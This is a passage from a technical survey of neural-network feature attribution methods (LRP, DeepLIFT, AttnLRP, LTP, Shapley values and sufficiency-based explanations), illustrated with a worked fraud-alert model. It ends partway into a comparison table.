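Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if positive and 0 otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, including a positive bias. The basic rule can produce huge scores when contributions nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to 0. The epsilon rule prevents this but loses some relevance, and nearly all of it when ε is very large. The positive-only rule leaves out negative contributions. It is one case of Bach and colleagues' alpha-beta rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. The later gamma rule equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

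Biases break exact conservation. Under the basic rule, a bias receives the share bⱼ/zⱼ of neuron j's relevance, and that share never reaches the input because a bias isn't a feature.

Users often apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses the epsilon rule in the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below it.

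### One fraud score, two networks

The fraud model is easy to build as a ReLU network. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for the joint term, and the output multiplies it by 6. The term for the amount can be 4·(1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₃)), and the night-time feature feeds directly into the output.

On the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1), the output of 11 consists of 6 from the joint neuron, 4 from the constant in the amount's term, 1 from night-time and nothing from the amount's neuron, which outputs 0. The joint neuron adds 1 for location, 1 for device and −1 for its bias to get 1, so the basic rule passes 6 to location, 6 to device and −6 to the bias. The feature scores are (6, 6, 0, 1), and the joint neuron's bias and the constant in the amount's term together receive the remaining −2. These scores equal gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) extends this result to any network with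 piecewise linear activations.

A second network could compute the amount's term as 4·(ReLU(2x₃) − ReLU(2x₃ − 1)) and give the same output as the first for every payment. For this payment, the two neurons receive relevance of 8 and −4. Under the basic rule, the −4 splits into −8 for the amount and +4 for the bias, so the amount still scores 0. But with the basic rule only at the output and the positive-only rule below it, the negative bias receives no relevance, so the amount scores 8 − 4 = 4.

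| Feature | Basic rule, either network | Mixed rules, first network | Mixed rules, second network | DeepLIFT, either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New device | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Amount | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Night-time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 13 | 7 | 11 | 11 |

Under the mixed rules, the amount ranks last in the first network and first in the second. With the gamma rule below the output, location and device each score 6(1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ) in the second network, while the amount scores 8γ/(1 + 2γ), so the amount ranks first only when γ exceeds 3.

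### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje developed DeepLIFT partly to deal with saturation (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). It runs the network on both the instance and a reference input, records how much each neuron changed, and passes back these differences instead of values. The method is complete by construction, meaning that the features' contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs.

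For a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight times its change. For an activation function, the rescale rule uses the ratio of the change in the neuron's output to the change in its input, which acts as a slope over a finite step. These ratios multiply from layer to layer as derivatives do, so one backward pass produces all the scores.

With a reference of zeros, the joint neuron's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The ratio of output change to input change is ½, which gives location and device 3 points each. In the first network, the amount lowers its neuron's input from 1 to −1 and the output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is again ½. Multiplying it by the output weight of −4 and the input change of −2 gives the amount 4 points. The neuron outputs 0 on this payment but still passes back credit because its output on the reference was 1.

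*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports that the rescale rule matches gradient times input when the reference is zero and the activation functions pass through the origin. The match also requires a network without biases. The fraud network meets the paper's two conditions, yet the two methods disagree about three of its four features.

With a zero reference, the rescale rule, like integrated gradients, gives all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which splits the credit equally by averaging the effect that a neuron's positive inputs have with and without its negative ones.

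"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested the rankings by erasing up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) from handwritten digits to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule shifted the classifier furthest towards the target digit. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in that network and that the test was a poor measure of DeepLIFT's main advantage.

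### Should the wiring matter?

The mixed LRP rules violate implementation invariance, since the two fraud networks have identical outputs but their inputs get different relevance scores. This is hard to defend to a customer who asks why a payment scored 11, because swapping one network for the other would change the explanation of every such payment without changing any payment's score.

DeepLIFT gives the amount 4 points in both networks because the amount doesn't interact with other features, so completeness fixes its score. It isn't invariant in general. A third network could compute the joint term as

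6·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 2x₂)).

The inner neuron is active only when x₁ + x₂ is below 1, where the outer neuron outputs 0 anyway, so no payment's score changes. But the rescale rule now gives location 2.67 and device 3.33, so they are no longer tied.

Defenders of LRP can reply that an explanation can legitimately depend on how a network computes its output. Bach and colleagues wanted relevance to reflect the messages that neurons pass during classification, and the first two fraud networks pass different messages. In the first, a high amount deactivates a neuron that would otherwise subtract 4 points, while in the second it activates neurons that together add 4. An engineer who plans to remove or edit neurons needs to know which happens.

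This is a good reason for the scores of neurons to differ, but it doesn't justify the amount's score of 0. The neuron in the first network is inactive because the amount is high, and LRP assigns the resulting 4 points to a bias. A user can at least detect that points are missing, since the scores sum to 7 instead of 11.

LRP's scores can depend on whether batch normalisation, a rescaling step common in image networks, is a separate layer. To reduce this dependence, researchers first merge it into the neighbouring layer, according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

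### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain steps that the rules above don't cover. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a vector. An attention layer updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. It compares vectors called queries and keys to score each pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. Its output is therefore a product of weights and values, both of which depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its size.

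The simpler solution, which Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 and others call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from Reduan Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, gives half the relevance of each product to each factor. The weights' half then has to pass back through softmax. If softmax turns scores sᵢ into weights pᵢ, the rule is

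R(sᵢ) = sᵢ·(R(pᵢ) − pᵢ·Σₖ R(pₖ)).

This step doesn't conserve relevance. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) justify the loss by noting that softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are 0, as if it had a bias. Both methods treat the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant. Arras and colleagues also prove that AttnLRP is gradient times input with some gradients blocked or halved, which let them compute it 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software does.

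Equal splitting makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, You and colleagues take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6, so the top feature changes from 4 to 2. They found the same effect in a small attention network without softmax, trained on handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores under the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, although both versions of the network had the same weights and computed the same function.

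*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of individual operations that automatic-differentiation software records. This makes LRP easier to use on new architectures, but the graph also includes the order in which the program performs multiplications.

Earlier LRP methods also lost the relevance assigned to positional information, which transformers need to know where each token stands. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds rules that return this relevance to the token. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3 8B, its rankings raised one perturbation score slightly, from AttnLRP's 0.365 to 0.377, and on next-word prediction from 0.559 to 0.562. The method's final step keeps only positive relevance, so the ranking can't show which tokens counted against the output.

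### How well the rankings match the model

Arras and colleagues tested rankings on about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They ranked the tokens by their contribution to the difference between the model's scores for the two forms, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the top two. They counted only sentences where the model chose correctly.

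| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Gradient size | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random order | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit also divides the output among tokens, but it traces contributions only through the attention layers. The special propagation rules help, since plain gradient times input was no better than chance on GPT-2. However, the best method varied by model, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form used the subject to do so.

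You et al. instead compared rankings with leave-one-out scores, which are occlusion scores for single tokens. They used BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. On single sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, a gap they attribute largely to the softmax rule. On full reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

Leave-one-out is a questionable standard because it underrates redundant features. In the same study, the researchers removed tokens in ranked order, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the gap between the results. On full reviews, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. A larger gap indicates a better ranking, so both LRP methods did better than leave-one-out on this test, even though their rankings disagreed with it.

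*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, LTP, that sends back a vector instead of relevance. LTP starts from the vector that the model uses to score the target token and carries it back through a linear approximation of the network. Each input token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with that token's input vector.

They tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. One test zeroed the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. The other zeroed the vectors of all the remaining tokens, which should leave that probability high. The table shows the area under the second test's curve minus the area under the first's, so higher is better.

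| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP had the best total on all three data sets, with a large lead on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On questions about a passage, it barely beat averaged attention weights, which were slightly better at finding the tokens whose removal hurt most. The comparison included neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP, so it doesn't show that LTP improves on them.

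LTP also requires choosing how to divide weight between the routes that carry content and those that control attention and gating. Input rankings were best when the content routes had 50–70% of the weight, and Jantsch and colleagues used 50% throughout. They don't require conservation, and on 200 factual sentences the normalised gap between the summed scores and the output was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. LTP's scores can therefore rank tokens usefully without being shares of the output.

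## Shapley values: the average effect of adding a feature

Shapley values, unlike LTP's scores, are shares of the output by construction. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. For a model, a feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The average includes adding the feature first, to an empty input, adding it last, to complete the full input, and every case in between. For the fraud alert, the two extremes put location last and device first.

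### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of d players and a function v that gives a value to every set S of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees come to work. If employee i joins a group S, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

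φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i.

Each weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive one at a time in random order. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, so this happens in |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! of the d! possible orders.

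When Shapley values are used to explain a model, the players are the features, and v(S) is usually the model's output when only the features in S are present. This is the function F(x_S) from the section on removing features, so the analyst again has to decide what replaces the absent features.

### One fraud alert, two games

For the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, the amount always adds 4 points and night-time always adds 1 point, so these are their Shapley values. Location adds 6 points if device has already been added, and nothing otherwise. Device comes before location in half of the 24 orders, so location's Shapley value is 3, and so is device's. The formula gives the same result, since the four sets that contain device but not location have weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which sum to 1/2.

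The Shapley values are (3, 3, 4, 1), the same as the integrated gradients values from this reference. They sum to 11. The amount ranks first because location and device split the 6 points they produce together, getting 3 each.

Now suppose that each absent feature takes a random value, drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko made this assumption, according to Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The joint term, 6·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), now has a positive average even when features are absent:

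- With location and device both present, the term is 6.
- With only one present, it is 6 times the other's random value, which averages 3.
- With neither present, fix x₁ at u. The average of max(0, u + x₂ − 1) over x₂ is u²/2, and the average of that over u is 1/6, so the term averages 1.

Location therefore contributes 2 points if it is added before device and 3 points if it is added after, for an average of 2.5. The amount's term is 4 for random values above 0.5 and averages 2 for those below, so it averages 3 when the amount is absent. Adding the amount contributes only 1 point, and adding night-time contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

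| Feature | Absent = 0 | Absent = uniform on [0, 1] | Absent = drawn from the bank's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 3 | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| New device | 3 | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| Amount | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Night-time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 11 | 6.5 | 8.44 |

In the uniform game, the average output is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5, and the Shapley values sum to 11 − 4.5 = 6.5. The amount drops from first to third in the ranking. Marginal and conditional replacement happen to give the same values in the last column.

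### What the axioms prove

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the value of a game satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v of all players minus v of none. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never changes v gets 0.
- Linearity, or additivity: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

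Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also gives a quick way to calculate the values. Any game is a sum of simple games. In each simple game, one group earns a fixed amount, possibly negative, only when all its members are present. Players outside the group get nothing, by the dummy condition, and those inside split the amount equally, by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, a player's value in the full game is the sum of its shares in the simple games. With a zero reference, the fraud game consists of 6 points for location and device together, 4 for the amount and 1 for night-time. In the uniform game, location and device earn 2 points each on their own and 1 more when both are present, so each gets 2 + ½ = 2.5.

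Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the same formula by replacing linearity with a condition they call consistency. Under this condition, if a model changes so that each of a feature's marginal contributions stays the same or grows, the feature's score must not fall.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that the Saabas method, an older method for decision trees, breaks this condition. The method follows the instance down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. Suppose a disease-risk model returns 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and all combinations are equally common. If the tree splits on fever first, a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. A second model adds 10 points for cough,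 and its tree splits on cough first. The same patient now gets 25 for cough and 40 for fever, so cough ranks below fever even though it affects the output more than before. The Shapley values are 30 for each symptom in the first model, and 35 for cough and 30 for fever in the second.

Lundberg and Lee also claimed that their other conditions imply symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a product of three features that are nearly always 0. Adding the features in one fixed order satisfies those conditions but credits almost all of the output to whichever feature is added last.

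### The many Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem takes the game v as given, so it doesn't determine which column of the table above to use. Each column satisfies all four axioms for its own game. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi list methods that retrain the model on each subset of features, average over matching data, average over independent features or use a single reference input, all of which produce Shapley values. An early version of the abstract says this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a justification, while the published version says "inapplicable". *The Explanation Game* similarly criticizes papers for justifying the axioms and the algorithms but saying little about why they chose a particular game. The next section uses another game, which defines v by whether the alert fires instead of by the score.

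Sundararajan and Najmi show that the choice of game alone can give every feature the same score. Suppose v(S) is the average output over the rows of data that match the instance on the features in S. If no other row shares any of the instance's values, matching on any one feature leaves only the instance itself. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the instance's output and the average, and the others get zero. Each feature comes first equally often across all orders, so their scores are equal. In a test on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten tie. Matching on similar instead of identical values helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

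As the body mass index example showed, conditional scores also depend on which features count as players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding even a fully redundant feature can change the scores. Suppose the bank's data also has a column for foreign currency, which always equals location and device and which the model ignores. Under conditional replacement, the three columns split 5.94 points equally, getting 1.98 each. The amount, with 2 points, moves into first place, although neither the model nor the payment has changed.

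Sundararajan and Najmi get a uniqueness result about the model itself by fixing a single reference input and adding two axioms to linearity, dummy and symmetry. The first is that changing a feature's units must not change its score. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Only the Shapley values for that reference satisfy all five axioms. Replacing the second added axiom with one about proportionality makes integrated gradients the only method that qualifies. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero reference, integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

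The analyst still has to choose the reference, but Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For a refused loan, the reference could share the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics. Those features would then score 0, and the ranking would contain only features the applicant could change.

### Computing the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires computing v for all 2^d sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. There are three common ways to avoid this.

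**Permutation sampling** draws random orders and adds the features one by one, as SAGE does, recording how much v changes each time. Each order takes d + 1 evaluations of v and gives one contribution for every feature. The contributions in each order sum to the correct total, so their averages do too. The variance of the estimates falls in proportion to the number of orders, which means that halving the typical error takes four times as many. Pairing each order with its reverse often helps. In the fraud game, a single such pair gives the exact answer, because location comes before device in one order and after it in the other. (How much sampling error disturbs a ranking is a matter for the section on noise.)

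**KernelSHAP** fits a linear model to v, much as LIME does, but weights each set S by

(d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|) ),

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, each set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and each set of two has a weight of 1/8. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must match them exactly. LIME gives the most weight to inputs close to the instance, whereas this kernel favours nearly empty and nearly full inputs equally. Lundberg and Lee proved that the resulting coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit uses every set. In practice, the program samples sets.

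*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) observes that other weights also produce recognisable quantities. LIME with a very wide kernel matched the Shapley values of (3, 3, 4, 1) for the fraud alert, but only because no more than two features interact. For a product of three features that all equal 1, LIME with this kernel would give each feature 1/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3.

Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods for estimating Shapley values on tree models for three data sets. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with its complement converged fastest on the data sets with 10 and 79 features. On the one with 280 features, methods that estimate each feature's value separately did better, probably because they could stop drawing samples for features with little effect.

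**TreeSHAP** works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, but does not need to sample feature sets. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each branch, so it handles all the sets at once. For d features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time grows with T·L·D² instead of T·L·2^d. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

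TreeSHAP is fast, but its users still have to choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values. According to Chen and colleagues, one version computes the marginal values exactly for a chosen set of reference rows. Another gives a biased approximation of the conditional values. When a split uses an absent feature, this version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training data that went down it.

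Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, applies the Shapley rule layer by layer, so it loses the guarantees of Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its scores, like AttnLRP's, can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs.

### Is a fair share an explanation?

The four axioms are persuasive as rules for paying employees, who have a claim to the profit and could refuse to work. Using them to explain a model needs another justification, because features have no such claim.

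Kumar and colleagues question the linearity axiom. They argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning here, and quote a game-theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without it, other rules are possible, such as giving 0 to features that never change v and dividing the total equally among the others. Each feature of the flagged payment would then get 11/4 = 2.75. Linearity is therefore what allows the amount to outrank night-time. Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity seems necessary for explaining additive models, but object to applying it to models that aren't additive. Their example is a product of independent features that each average 0. The output is 0 on average unless every feature is present, so all the features get equal shares. With two features at values 10 and 0.1, each gets ½, although a small change in the second moves the output 100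 times as much as the same change in the first.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) had already defended linearity on the grounds that it lets one explain a linear ensemble by combining the explanations of its parts. Sundararajan and Najmi had also defended it, describing attribution as a kind of forced linearisation that should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Consistency is a stronger reply because it rules out equal division without adding games together. If the amount were worth 8 points instead of 4, equal division would raise night-time's score from 2.75 to 3.75, although night-time's contributions hadn't changed. Consistency forbids this because a feature's score can't change if its contributions stay the same.

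The product example is a weaker objection to Shapley values than it seems, because setting either feature to its average reduces the output to zero. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable measure of how much each feature contributed, though they don't show which small change would affect the output most.

Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over subsets. Each marginal contribution measures something specific, such as how much location adds when only the amount is known. It isn't clear that the average of them all measures anything a person would want to know. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. For a beetle with both, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. With a zero reference, the Shapley values would be 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation.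 This ranking agrees with the human preference, so the objection applies more to the shares than to the order.

I know of no axiom that answers this objection, and there is some evidence that the standard weights aren't the best for every purpose.

*WeightedSHAP* (2022) weights the subsets differently, and in its tests the top features reproduced the model's predictions with significantly smaller error than the top features by Shapley value. Shapley's theorem implies that changing the weights while keeping the other axioms gives up efficiency, so the scores no longer sum to the output difference.

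Critics also object that Shapley values come in competing versions. Chen and colleagues reply that any method must divide credit somehow among correlated features, and that the coefficients of a linear regression have the same problem. They, too, would choose between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose.

In some experiments, people divided the credit themselves. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the first fever-and-cough model and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5 because their best score was 5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers were much closer to these than to the alternatives. These results support Shapley values as a way of sharing credit, but the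 experiments didn't test whether the values help anyone understand a model. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

### What one score per feature hides

Consider a third fraud model, in which location and device add points separately:

h = 3·x₁ + 3·x₂ + 4·min(1, 2·x₃) + x₄.

With a zero reference, the flagged payment has the same Shapley values, (3, 3, 4, 1), under f and h. But a familiar location would lower f's score to 5, which is too low for an alert, and h's score only to 8. A customer who saw these Shapley values couldn't tell whether the score would fall to 5 or to 8.

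SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for trees, separate the two cases. For features i and j, the interaction given a set S is

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The interaction between features i and j, given a set S of other features, is how much more i adds when j is present than when it is absent. The method averages this interaction over the sets S with Shapley-style weights and gives half to each feature. Subtracting a feature's share of its interactions from its Shapley value leaves its main effect. Under f, the interaction of location and device is 6 for every S, so each feature gets 3 from the interaction and has a main effect of 0. Under h, the interaction is 0 and both main effects are 3.

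Interaction values also depend on the game. When absent features are drawn uniformly, the interaction under f is only 6 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and location and device each have a main effect of 2.

Pairwise scores can't fully describe interactions among three or more features. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends the scores to groups of up to k features. This makes the explanation longer, since 100 features already form 4,950 pairs. As with grouped features, location and device would share one entry in the ranking, with no order between them.

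### Scores of zero

Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes v scores 0. Other features can also score 0, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*. A Shapley value is an average, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Suppose a model adds 2 points for a night-time payment if the amount is 0 and subtracts 2 points if the amount is 1. The amount has no other effect. For a night-time payment with an amount of 1 and a zero reference, night-time contributes +2 if it is added first and −2 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0, so it ranks last by absolute value. Yet changing the payment to daytime would raise its score by 2 points. The interaction value shows this effect, because night-time adds 4 points less when the amount is 1 than when it is 0.

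Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common, but they know of no general condition that rules it out. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. Someone who needs to know whether a model uses a feature, such as an auditor checking for a protected characteristic, should look at the separate contributions as well as their average. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a further problem, that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones when relevance is defined by the decision.

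## Sufficient sets of features and degrees of responsibility

A customer whose payment triggers a fraud alert usually cares about the alert, not the score of 11 behind it. The alert depends only on whether the score exceeds 5.5. Explaining the decision instead of the output changes which features matter. For the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1), the amount drops from first in the Shapley ranking to a tie for last.

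### Sets that fix the decision

A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Write κ(x) for the decision on input x, and v for the instance. Then S is sufficient if

κ(x) = κ(v) for every x with x_S = v_S.

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call such a set an abductive explanation and read it as the rule that if these features have these values, the model makes this decision.

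For the flagged payment, location and device form a sufficient set because their joint term alone adds 6 points. If either drops to 0, the score can't exceed 5, so every sufficient set must contain both, and {location, device} is the only minimal one.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that one could change to overturn the decision. The alert has two, {location} and {device}. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so the same features appear in both collections. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Location and device are relevant to the alert, and the amount and night-time are not.

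To find one minimal sufficient set, a program can start with all the features and try dropping them one at a time, restoring any feature whose removal breaks the guarantee. This takes only one check per feature, but each check covers every possible input, so the program usually needs an automated reasoner. Listing all minimal sufficient sets is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

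### The case against Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that a measure of importance should give irrelevant features a score of 0 and relevant features a nonzero score. They show that exact Shapley values often fail both requirements, and conclude that these values mislead people about which features matter.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* uses Occam's razor to justify tying a feature's importance to its relevance. If a sufficient set contains an irrelevant feature, a smaller sufficient set leaves it out. So no explanation needs that feature, and no minimal change that overturns the decision involves it.

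One of their classifiers has four features that are each 0 or 1. It returns 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. On the instance (0, 0, 0, 0), it returns 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet if absent features take random values, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the other three have −0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature ranks first by absolute value.

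The score of x₁ comes from cases where other features are still unknown. Only 3 of the 16 possible inputs give an output of 1, and all 3 are among the 8 inputs with x₁ = 0. Learning that x₁ = 0 first therefore raises the expected output by 3/16. Learning it second or third adds 1/4, and learning it last adds nothing, so the average over the four positions is 11/64.

This score is positive, so x₁ pushes towards 1 while the decision is 0. One could object that a list of the features that favoured the decision would therefore put x₁ last. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that x₁ plays no part in setting or changing the decision. They also found that signs don't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. For 11.65% of the functions they tested, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign on at least one instance.

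They tested all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, which have 1,048,544 instances between them.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 1,664 |

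The percentages overstate how common the problem is for a single decision, because a function counts if the problem occurs on even one of its 16 instances. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at most about 10% of instances, and ranks first on about 0.16%.

Most of these functions don't resemble trained models, but Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public data sets with 6 to 10 binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 3.1% of instances for one tree and 59.4% for another, and on more than half for three of the six. The SHAP program added further errors, reproducing the exact Shapley order on only 3.53% of 3,200 instances.

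The problem also occurs in models other than classifiers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a model with two binary features that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1. On the instance (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output, but its Shapley value is 0 because it adds α if it comes before x₂ and subtracts α if it comes after. The Shapley value of x₂ is α, which can be arbitrarily large. The paper shows that similar problems occur in models with a limit on how steeply their output can change.

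### Does importance have to follow relevance?

The fraud alert example supports the critics. With a reference of zeros, the amount has the highest Shapley value, 4 points. A customer who took this to be the main reason for the alert might try a smaller payment, but even with an amount of 0, the score would be 7 and the alert would still fire.

However, relevance depends on where the bank sets its threshold. If the alert fired above 3.5, the amount would be sufficient by itself. If it fired above 10.5, all four features would be necessary, including night-time, which adds only 1 point. The model, the payment and the score of 11 are the same in both cases. An analyst who reviews payments in descending order of score needs to know what produced the 11 points, and the amount contributes 4 of them at any threshold.

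An irrelevant feature can also have a large effect on the model. In the four-feature classifier, setting x₁ to 1 forces the output to 0 whatever the other features are. x₁ is irrelevant to the instance (0, 0, 0, 0) only because its current value does not help guarantee the decision. In the fraud model, if the device value fell to 0.5, the score would be 8 and the alert would depend on the amount.

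Finally, sufficiency covers every combination of values, including those that never occur. Location and device are always equal in the bank's data, so either one alone guarantees the alert for those payments. The definition requires both because it also covers payments where the two differ, which the bank has never seen.

Marques-Silva and Huang overstate their case when they call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". Their examples show that a ranking of contributions to the output can't be read as a ranking of what guaranteed the decision, but not that the contributions are wrong as shares of the output. The two-feature model is harder to dismiss because x₁ guarantees the output itself and still scores 0, another case of contributions cancelling in the average.

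### Changing the game

The critics later located the fault more precisely. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the misleading scores to the choice of game and not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. They propose two games about the decision:

- In the similarity game, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features outside S take random values.
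- In the sufficiency game, v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise.

The table compares them with the original game for the flagged payment. In the similarity game, absent features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Location and device together still add 6·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) points. The chance of an alert is therefore about 0.25 when no feature is known, and the four scores sum to about 0.75.

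| Feature | Score, absent features at 0 | Similarity game | Sufficiency game |
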